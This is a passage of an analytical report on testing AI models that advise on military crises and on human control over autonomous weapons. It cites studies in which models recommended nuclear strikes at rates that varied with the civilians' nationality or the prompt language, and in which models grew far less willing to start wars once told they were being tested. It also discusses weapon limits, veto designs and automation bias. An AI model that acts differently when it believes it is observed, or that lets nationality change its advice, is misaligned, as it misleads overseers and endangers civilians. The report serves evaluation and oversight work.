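In November 2026 the writer Samuel Fitoussi ran a much smaller, informal test, reported in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026). Fitoussi asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 0 of 32 runs when those civilians were American, 13 when they were French and 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this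 pattern.

Thirty-two runs of one question are weak evidence of a model's general behaviour, but a gap between 0 and 27 is far too large to be due to chance. The law of proportionality protects civilians equally, whatever their nationality. An armed force can repeat this check on its own scenarios by changing only the country names.

### A test procedure

For the standoff at the border, testers could proceed as follows.

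1. **Write the scenarios and the limits.** Before anyone runs the model, commanders and lawyers write perhaps 30 crises and decide which advice would be unacceptable in each. At the border, that might be any recommendation to strike while talks continue and no report shows preparations to fire.
2. **Make altered copies.** Some copies change only the wording, the order of the options or the language, and the advice should stay the same. Others change a fact that ought to matter, such as a report that the crew is fuelling the rockets. A model that gives the same cautious answer to every copy is consistent but useless.
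3. **Test for agreement with the user.** In one copy, the officer writes that an attack is coming. In another, the officer writes that this is only an exercise. The 20 reports are identical, so any steady difference in the advice comes from the officer's opinion.
4. **Plant a false report.** One report states that the village is empty, while two others mention children at its school. Testers count how often the summary repeats the false claim as fact, points out the conflict or leaves the matter out. They also trace every statement in the summary to a report, which reveals invented facts.
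5. **Give the same material to people.** Officers who have not seen the test answer the same questions with the same reports. Several have to answer each one, because experts disagree and a single officer's answer is not a standard. Different officers should get the reworded copies, since people remember what they said before.
6. **Repeat every question.** Testers then record how often each answer appears and how far the runs agree.

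Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends several of these steps, including repeating runs, randomizing the order of options and changing the country. It also advises checking whether a multiple-choice test leaves out answers that models would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Most of the alternatives the models gave were close to a listed option, often with a condition attached.

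Generating a model's answers takes much less work than reading them. Thirty scenarios with ten copies each and 30 runs per copy produce 9,000 answers. Testers can have the model choose from fixed options in all 9,000 runs and have people read a random sample of written advice.

### Reading answers that vary

Jensen and colleagues put each of their escalation questions to each model five times. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the questions. The figure was 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

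Agreement between a few runs is weak evidence of safety. If a model recommends a strike with probability p each time, the chance that n independent runs all agree on whether to strike is:

**chance of full agreement = pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a model recommends a strike one time in ten, five runs of the same question will all produce the same answer 59 per cent of the time, and that answer will almost always be restraint. Testers need to run the question 29 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one strike recommendation.

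The average rate also conceals where the bad advice occurs. Here are two invented models that each answer 100 questions ten times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that recommend a strike | 10% | 10% |
| Pattern | Always on the same 10 questions | One time in ten on every question |
| Questions on which all ten runs agree | 100 | About 35 |
| Questions with at least one recommendation to strike | 10 | About 65 |

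A force might use model A if it can work out what the ten questions have in common and exclude that kind of crisis, but it can't do this with model B. DeepSeek was closer to model B, since 78 per cent of its nuclear recommendations came on questions where other runs gave a non-nuclear answer.

Researchers often summarise consistency with Krippendorff's alpha:

**α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

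Alpha, a measure of agreement between runs, equals 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Testers can make a switch from "wait" to "nuclear strike" count for more than a switch between two conventional options. But alpha is misleading when nearly all answers are the same. When asked whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, DeepSeek almost always advised against it, yet its alpha was about 0 because chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement. Testers should therefore also report the raw share of matching answers.

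A staff might run the model five times and take the majority answer. This filters out rare mistakes, but it makes mistakes that appear in most runs even more frequent. If the model mistakenly recommends a strike in 10 per cent of runs, the majority answer will be a strike less than 1 per cent of the time. If it does so in 60 per cent of runs, the majority answer will be a strike 68 per cent of the time. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

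A model's answers can also vary because the question is hard. If ten officers split six to four, a model whose answers split the same way may be reflecting the dilemma fairly. But a commander who asks only once will see one side, and should be shown the split.

### Objections to these tests

**Games differ from deployment.** Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that games between models teach us about the models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That is a good reason not to use these games to forecast wars, but they can still be useful to testers, who want to learn about the model.

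A military system will have its own instructions, documents and tools, and may behave differently from the model alone. None of these studies shows whether it does. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, accepts wargames as stress tests that can expose failures, but not as proof that a model is safe to use. As with other simulations, an alarming result is a reason to test the complete system, while a reassuring one is weak evidence of safety.

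The studies largely confirm that the prompt produces the result. League and Dawson found that models avoided war in a border dispute between two nuclear powers, even after one side gained new weapons. When they told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the simulated conflict turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and, unlike Payne, let the models write their own moves, so they cannot tell which difference mattered.

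*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game where a nuclear launch guaranteed victory without retaliation, changing only the language. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. Five of the models launched in most runs regardless of language.

Panda and Reddie suspect a deeper cause, that writing on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve and contains little about backing down. Both explanations may be partly right, because a model's behavior changes with its instructions, but models given the same instructions also behave differently. Sensitivity to instructions matters for screening because real headquarters have objectives and deadlines, and a test without them would be unrealistic.

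**Models may behave differently when they recognise a test.** Chupilkin measured this by adding one sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness to start a war fell from about 21 to 7, with declines in all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 27 to almost 0. The number of models influenced most by civilian deaths rose from three to 12, mainly because the chance of winning mattered less.

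The experiment shows that an obvious safety test can make a model look more peaceful than it is. It does not show how often models recognise a test without being told, and recognising one could also make a model look more aggressive. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, so some of those launches may reflect an assumption that nothing was at stake. Testers should compare a version that announces the test with one that looks like ordinary staff work, and should not rely on either alone if the results differ.

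Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over nuclear use. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI can still overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis and amplify their blind spots. The simulations don't test this because none measures whether reading a model's advice changes a person's decision. Finding out whether officers catch bad advice requires experiments with officers.

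Commanders can choose only among the options presented to them, and the models in Payne's games never chose a concession. If a staff asks a model for three courses of action at the border, testers can check part of this problem by counting how often at least one is to wait, talk or pull back, and comparing that with the lists that officers write.

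## Designing human control over the use of force

Once tests show where a system tends to fail, designers have to decide how people will guard against those failures. A person might approve each attack, watch the system and step in when something goes wrong, or set limits before launch. Much of the debate over this choice is about "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep enough understanding, authority and time to direct each use of force and answer for it.

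### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". A month later, *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, argued that this promise was too ambiguous to be of much use. The group shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews. The paper cited British military doctrine from 2011, which called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and considered this entirely legal if the system could apply the rules of IHL properly. Somebody would still choose the aircraft's mission, so a government could field it and claim to have kept its promise.

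The group therefore asked for *meaningful* control over each attack, and set three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 (2015) later added that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

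The words "individual attack" matter as much as "meaningful". One attack may include several objects, such as four rocket launchers in the same field, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out several attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. By that standard, control is doubtful when a commander releases a munition in the morning to hit any launcher it finds until dusk, because the field may look very different by the afternoon. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that people soon dropped these words from the phrase, which left it unclear whether they wanted control over weapons, over the functions that select and attack targets, or over attacks.

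The three requirements rest on a claim about law. The British doctrine treated proportionality as a problem that a machine would find difficult to solve. Article 36 replied that the problem has no solution, because no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. In its view, the proportionality rule works only because a person makes a moral judgement and could have chosen otherwise. If that is right, better software would not remove the need for a person to make that judgement.

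### Three accounts of what control requires

Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) starts from weapons already in use. A fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet few people would call the missile uncontrolled. But a person in a closed room who fired a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb came on would not control it, because they would have no idea what it would hit.

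They drew three components of human control from such comparisons. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the setting to know that the attack is lawful. Third, designers, testers and trainers have done their work well enough for people to control the weapon effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre rejected a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. They replied that soldiers have lacked full awareness since the catapult, and that nobody can recall a rock once it is launched. Their reply shows that the stricter wording would outlaw too much. It is less convincing as a defence of autonomous weapons, because a commander's ignorance of the area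 matters more when the weapon can search there for hours and select the target itself.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts philosophical theories of when people are responsible for what they do. It sets two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Testers check this by asking what the system would do if the facts were different, for example whether it would detect children standing beside the launcher and hold fire. A good test score is not enough, because the system may be relying on an irrelevant feature. One image classifier separated huskies from wolves by detecting snow in the background, and would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Software that recognises launchers by their camouflage nets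 could have the same fault.

*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be present at the attack. Similarly, we blame drunk drivers for deciding to drink, even if they were unable to control the car when it crashed.

The same person must meet both halves of the condition. Suppose the engineers know that the munition confuses timber lorries with launchers, but assume the commander is responsible for any mistake. The commander accepts that responsibility but does not know about this flaw. Nobody meets both halves, so a wrongful attack would leave what philosophers call a responsibility gap. A force could easily close this particular gap by giving the commander the test results before the launch.

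Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think a person always has to approve each attack shortly before it happens. They also doubt that existing targeting procedures are enough, since commanders may not understand complex weapons well. They acknowledge a limit to their account, which is that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control. This control helps to show who is guilty but does not make the attack lawful.

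The account of most practical use to designers came from a joint project of SIPRI and the ICRC. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, begin with the fact that the surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon, so its user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The user therefore needs reasonable certainty about the effects, and must exercise real judgement and intent in each attack. They sort the means of achieving this into three kinds:

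- **Limits on the weapon** restrict its types of target, area, duration and effects, and include fail-safe mechanisms.
- **Control of the setting** keeps civilians away, for example with a declared exclusion zone at sea, or with fences and warnings on land.
- **Human-machine interaction** lets people supervise the weapon and step in.

Most uses need all three kinds of control, but one kind can partly make up for another. If an enemy may jam the radio link that supervision depends on, the force can shorten the mission and narrow the list of targets. Boulanin and colleagues add a restriction that the philosophical account leaves open: designers' decisions, however careful, cannot replace the judgement of the people who use the weapon in a particular attack.

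### The American phrase

The United States prefers different wording, and its Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016 the American mission to the United Nations defended the phrase's flexibility, arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

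"Judgment" is looser than "control" about timing, because a commander can exercise judgment once, at launch, and have no influence over what the munition does afterwards. Before the directive's 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The components Horowitz proposed in 2015, before he became the Pentagon official in charge of that revision, would also allow such a launch if the commander was well enough informed. Article 36 would ask whether the afternoon's attack needed a new decision.

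The American wording may soon be revised or become law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would put the phrase into law. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year.

### Approve, supervise or set limits

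For the munition that hunts launchers, the main design choices look like this:

| | Approval of each attack | Supervision with a veto | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Looks at the truck that the munition has found and authorises the attack | Watches the munition and can call off an attack | Chooses the target types, area and duration before launch |
| If the person does nothing | No attack | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead |
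| If jamming cuts the link | No attack | The veto is lost | The limits still apply |
| Main weakness | Takes time, and approval can become a reflex | Needs constant attention and enough time to step in | Nobody looks at this particular truck |

Approval and a veto can look almost identical on a screen, but they have opposite defaults. If a supervisor has 20 seconds to veto an attack on a truck and is looking at another screen, the munition attacks, whereas if the attack required approval, the truck would drive away. A force that worries more about hitting the wrong vehicle than about letting a launcher escape should therefore prefer approval when there is time for it.

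The degree of human involvement in choosing a target also varies. In a scheme that Boulanin and colleagues take from Daniele Amoroso and others, a person may find the target unaided, pick one from a list provided by the system, or confirm a single target the system has selected. The last two count as human control only if the person really deliberates. Designers can help by showing the person the image, its surroundings and a well-calibrated estimate of how accurate the identification is.

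The form of control often depends more on policy than on hardware. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. The company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", able to intervene, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision to engage. A commander under pressure could quickly drop such a rule. If a force wants to rely on human approval, engineers should build the weapon so that it cannot attack without that approval.

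A force can have a person choose the target and let the weapon finish the attack alone if jamming, the usual argument against requiring human approval, cuts the signal. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could keep adjusting their flight after losing the signal. An analyst could do the same with a single truck. This works only while it is clear what the person chose. Just Security describes a brigade sending a swarm of drones against a particular group of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, the American definitions do not settle whether the swarm may hunt them one by one.

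Some forces already rely mainly on limits set in advance. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier in which ten drones flew into a field near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, and killed at least two combatants. People had selected the area, and AI identified the targets within it. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". A boundary with few other limits gives people little control over the use of force, because the safety of anyone who enters the area depends entirely on the software.

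### The measures in the December 2025 text

The states in the CCW talks have drafted a fuller list of limits. Under the rolling text of the GGE on LAWS, the expert group that conducts those talks, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that these weapons comply with the law. The phrase joins the American word to the campaigners' one. The text then lists measures that states "should" take. Applied to the munition, with invented settings, they might look like this:

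| Measure | Setting for the munition | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations | A named commander authorises each launch after taking legal advice | The commander relies on an old count of civilians |
| Types of target | Two named models of launcher | The software takes a timber lorry for one of them |
| Duration | 90 minutes | A family arrives after ten minutes |
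| Area | Five by five kilometres, excluding the village | A lorry drives through the permitted area |
| Number of engagements | One | The one attack is on the wrong vehicle |
| No significant change to the mission by the system itself | The software cannot add target types or learn in flight | The software already had a fault at launch |
| Deactivation | A radio recall, and a timer that disarms the munition | Jamming blocks the recall before the timer runs out |

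The ban on self-modification protects the value of the tests as well as the commander's intentions. If the software keeps learning in flight, the munition that attacks is not quite the one that testers examined.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. A human has to assess the legal obligations, but could do so before launch. A veto is also optional, because the text calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction. A munition with a timer and no radio would therefore comply. The text also restricts the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. Like the responsible-AI principles, it contains no numbers. Those responsible must be able to "adequately" anticipate the effects, and each state decides what is adequate.

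### What a limit does to the risk

Suppose the munition, searching a large area for six hours, meets 40 vehicles that are not launchers. Each has a 0.5 per cent chance of triggering an attack. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is:

**chance = 1 − (1 − f)^k**

Here f is the chance of a false positive at each encounter and k is the number of encounters. With 40 encounters, the munition completes the mission without a mistake about 82 per cent of the time, which leaves an 18 per cent chance of a wrongful attack. If the commander limits the mission so that the munition meets only ten such vehicles, that chance falls to 5 per cent.

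| Non-targets met | Chance of a wrongful attack if f is 0.5% | Chance of a wrongful attack if f is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18% | 4% |
| 10 | 5% | 1% |

Cutting the number of encounters by three quarters helps almost as much as making the software five times more accurate, and the commander can do it without waiting for an upgrade.

However, four missions that each meet ten vehicles carry the same combined 18 per cent risk as one mission that meets 40. A shorter search of a smaller area also has less chance of finding a launcher. If the risk of a mistake and the chance of finding a launcher both fall by three quarters, the force makes about as many mistakes per launcher destroyed as before. Limits improve that ratio only when the commander knows something useful, for instance that a launcher fired from a certain wood an hour ago, or that the lorries stay parked at night. The gaps between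 short missions also help, because they give someone time to look at the area again.

A limit on engagements prevents a reusable drone with four missiles from making three more mistakes after its first, but it does not change the chance of that first mistake. A limit on each munition also does not restrict a whole campaign. If a force releases 20 munitions and each meets ten non-targets, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 63 per cent.

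All these figures assume that errors are independent, that every vehicle is equally likely to be misjudged, and that no real launcher ends the mission early. If a shared fault made the software misjudge either every vehicle on a mission or none of them, as with the 100 batteries, cutting the encounters from 40 to 10 would not reduce the chance of a wrongful attack.

Differences in risk between objects matter at least as much. If timber lorries have a 5 per cent chance of triggering an attack and tractors almost none, a mission that meets ten lorries has a 40 per cent chance of a wrongful attack. Moving the boundary to exclude the sawmill road would remove most of that risk, but excluding a farm full of tractors would remove very little. Commanders therefore need to know which objects the software mistakes for targets, as well as how often it errs.

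### Is the term too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, meaningful human control could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Worse, states could endorse the phrase and believe they had agreed when each meant something different by it.

Defenders have responded by making the term more specific. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, proposes judging a weapon by time, geography and discernment. Boulanin and colleagues tested realistic scenarios at a workshop and concluded that the right mix of controls varies by case, but that people can use the same method to find it. They examine the weapon, the setting and the user, and strengthen one kind of control where another is weak.

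The law of war also uses vague words. The rule of proportionality sets no number for "excessive" civilian harm, and few people want to abolish it for that reason. But courts and armed forces have argued over past cases and can compare new ones with them, while meaningful human control has no comparable body of cases yet. Opponents who prefer the American phrase have the same difficulty, because "appropriate" is no clearer than "meaningful".

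The objection is a good one against the bare phrase but much weaker against a list of limits. "Ninety minutes, one attack, and no more than ten expected encounters with other vehicles" is specific enough for a tester to check and a commander to violate. The list does not establish how much risk is acceptable. Whether a 5 per cent risk is low enough depends on who is in the other vehicles and what the launcher will do if it survives.

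### Is human control too slow for missile defence?

If 20 missiles are flying towards a ship at 300 metres a second and its radar detects them 15 kilometres away, the crew has 50 seconds, or two and a half seconds per missile. Nobody can study each missile and approve each shot in that time. According to Horowitz and Scharre, at least 30 countries defend against such attacks with systems that fire without a separate human decision for each target.

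This means people cannot approve every shot, but they can control these systems in other ways. They decide the rules for engagement, switch the system on when they expect an attack, and can turn it off. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that where people are too slow to supervise a weapon well, stricter limits on the weapon and the setting in which it is used have to compensate. For example, a ship's crew can restrict the system to fast objects on a collision course and warn civilian aircraft away. In 2013, Article 36 acknowledged that such systems existed but complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set the limits.

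The Patriot shoot-downs show why those limits matter. The Tornado's crew died in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where speed and direction were unreliable signs of an enemy. Fast automatic fire is easier to justify over an empty sea than near an airbase.

The argument that speed justifies an exception does not apply to every weapon whose makers would like to use it. An incoming missile will hit a ship within a minute, but when a launcher under trees may be about to fire, a commander often still has time to send a second drone to check before attacking. Designers who claim the exception should have to show how many seconds the threat leaves and how many a person would need.

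### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 2 per cent of the non-targets they meet, and a machine wrongly attacks 0.5 per cent. Over 1,000 encounters with non-targets, the soldiers would make 20 wrongful attacks and the machine five, so a rule that gave the decision back to the soldiers would cause 15 more. Horowitz and Scharre thought states were unlikely to adopt any definition of control that ruled out weapons that make civilian casualties less likely.

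Even when a machine identifies targets more accurately than a person, a commander can keep control by choosing the area and hours in which it operates, without replacing its decisions. The commander also knows things that the machine's accuracy test did not cover, such as a refugee convoy due that afternoon. A person may also be the first to notice that conditions no longer match those of the test.

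A person who can only stop attacks can reduce wrongful ones even if they are less accurate than the machine. Suppose an analyst reviews every vehicle that the munition selects for attack, and wrongly approves 10 per cent of the non-targets among them. Working alone, this analyst would wrongly attack non-targets 20 times as often as the machine. But a wrongful attack now requires both to be wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of wrongly attacking each non-target encountered falls from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent, and the chance of at least one wrongful attack over 40 such encounters falls from 18 to about 2 per cent.

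In practice the gain will be smaller, because the same tarpaulin may fool both the machine and the analyst, and because the analyst has already seen the machine's answer. Only experiments with operators can measure how much smaller. The analyst will also reject some real launchers. Such errors may be unacceptable when a missed target means a missile hitting the ship, and the accuracy argument is strongest then. It is much weaker when a force is hunting lorries that it could find again tomorrow.

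Article 36's claim about moral agency would apply even to a machine that never misidentified anything. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem remains if a weapon can meet every existing legal rule. When the task is distinguishing a launcher from a lorry, it is hard to name one beyond making sure that somebody answers for mistakes. Proportionality is harder because a test can establish whether a vehicle was a launcher, but not how many villagers' lives its destruction was worth. A claim that the machine weighs those lives "more accurately" therefore has no clear meaning. A person should make that judgement for each attack, or at least for an area small enough and a period short enough that the judgement still holds.

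### Weapons aimed at people

The accuracy argument also depends on testers knowing who is a lawful target, and they often don't when people are out of uniform. Even a correct answer can become outdated, because a soldier who was a lawful target a moment ago may now be wounded or surrendering. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that limits on the weapon and its setting are unlikely to be enough against human targets. They think such weapons would probably need either a human supervisor in every case or a person to select each target, though a weapon whose targets are selected by a person would no longer be autonomous.

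The ICRC goes further in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), proposing to prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. They might kill civilians, or soldiers who are sick, wounded or surrendering, and their use could breach the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

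Two of its other reasons concern the weapons' use outside the battles designers have in mind. Police might acquire these weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also obtain or modify them. Greater accuracy would not resolve either concern and might worsen the second.

The ICRC would also limit the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries troops for a day. The bus is a lawful target while carrying them, but may be full of ordinary passengers by the time a munition reaches it. A tank is much less likely to stop being a lawful target. The December 2025 text restricted use to "military objects", but the draft the ICRC commented on in August 2026 had dropped the restriction.

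These limits have a military disadvantage. The truck-mounted launcher would remain a permitted target, even though its crew might die in the attack, because the weapon reacts to the vehicle, not the people. But if an enemy bolted rockets to ordinary timber lorries, the limits would bar autonomous munitions from attacking them. A person could still select each lorry for attack, though this is harder when the enemy is jamming the link. The disadvantage seems acceptable, given how easily the software would confuse such a lorry with the civilian ones around it.

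The proposed ban would leave a larger gap in its coverage of decision-support systems. If software marks a man as a fighter and an operator approves the strike after a glance, the weapon does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person has intervened. The man's protection then depends on whether the operator would notice a mistake.

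## Testing whether operators can catch mistakes

A person who reviews a system's recommendations can trust it too much or too little. Too much trust, known as automation bias, leads reviewers to miss the system's mistakes, and researchers divide it into two kinds of error. An analyst commits an error of commission by approving a strike on a timber lorry because the software labelled it a launcher, and an error of omission by overlooking a real launcher because the software did not flag it. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than they are.

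The standard example of too little trust is the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. "Aversion" may not be quite the right word. The US Navy's inquiry found that crew members reported a descending fighter while the ship's data showed a climbing aircraft sending a civilian code, so some of them seem to have misread the data rather than distrusted it. *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* also describes the case as one of misconstrued information.

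The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted a machine that was wrong, so training crews to doubt their machines might have saved the Tornado. That training alone would not have saved Flight 655, because the *Vincennes* crew drew the wrong conclusion from correct data.

### Experiments with civilians

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and either ten or seven seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

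Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a little more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. These rates measure how often people relied on the advice, not how often they were wrong, because some of the advice was right and following it improved people's answers.

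Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested the harm from bad advice more directly. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could mean killing children.

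| | 135 people, in a laboratory | 423 people, online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online participants did worse than chance, even though it had told them beforehand that it could be wrong. They changed their minds less readily when they had first identified civilians, so they were not simply careless.

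These rates look much higher than Horowitz and Kahn's 23 per cent, partly because Horowitz and Kahn counted every round with advice, including the roughly half in which the advice would have agreed with the first answer.

It may also have been reasonable for the participants to defer to a robot that seemed competent. They were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. Operators in a war often have the same problem, because they may never learn whether the last recommendation was correct. A general warning that the software can err does little to help them.

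### Workload, interface and training

People tend to rely more on advice when they are uncertain. In the laboratory experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, participants who deferred to the robot had been 49 per cent confident on average, compared with 66 per cent for those who kept to their own judgement. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Confidence can make people reject good advice as well as bad.

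Harder rounds raised the rate of changed answers by about 3.5 percentage points. The survey made rounds harder with both time limits and hidden features, so this result does not show the effect of time pressure alone. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues that a fighter pilot supervising a drone could overlook a civilian aircraft on a rapidly generated target list. That seems likely, but it is not an experimental result.

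Small differences in an interface may also matter. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment in which people identified targets together with a software agent. They distrusted it most when it reported what it "thinks" a target is, and less when it reported that it had "marked" one. The wording may explain the difference, because "thinks" prompts people to ask why. If so, operators will scrutinize a screen that reads "launcher identified" less than one that reads "possible launcher".

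Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, worry that people will defer more to language models because fluent replies look like the product of reasoning. Holbrook and colleagues' online experiment provides modest evidence that people defer more to humanlike machines. Participants gave way to a talking humanoid in 68 per cent of disagreements and to a plain machine with a text box in 65 per cent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that both simplistic and very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that designs which make people verify the output independently work best at reducing it.

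Reliably accurate software can also make its users worse at catching errors. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If a force halves its software's error rate, its operators may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

### How far the results apply to soldiers

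In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, respondents could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials in these rounds, including those where the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent.

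The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that aversion is the more common failing. This finding is doubtful because the count seems to include advice that agreed with the cadets' first answers, although the paper describes it as covering only advice that contradicted them. The paper counts 516 cadet trials. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 524 trials in total, whether or not the advice contradicted the first answer. Many of the "rejections" may therefore be cadets who were right from the start and had nothing to change.

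The gap in automation bias is better supported, though its cause is unclear. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they were nearly twice as likely to change their answers to follow a well-tested adviser as one still in testing, which is what a force would want. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for skill at the task and AI background. Neither had a significant effect of its own, so the study is weak evidence that AI courses in particular helped.

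The civilian experiments probably exaggerate how often trained soldiers would accept wrong advice on a simple visual task. But the cadets played only ten short rounds, and the results come from the easier five, in which they could check the answer against the guide. They were not deprived of sleep or given hundreds of recommendations to review, and the experiment could not measure errors of omission. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they want researchers to repeat the work with soldiers and police. The finding that uncertainty increases deference likely applies to operators too, but no force should assume that its operators would defer at the same rates.

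### The dispute over Lavender

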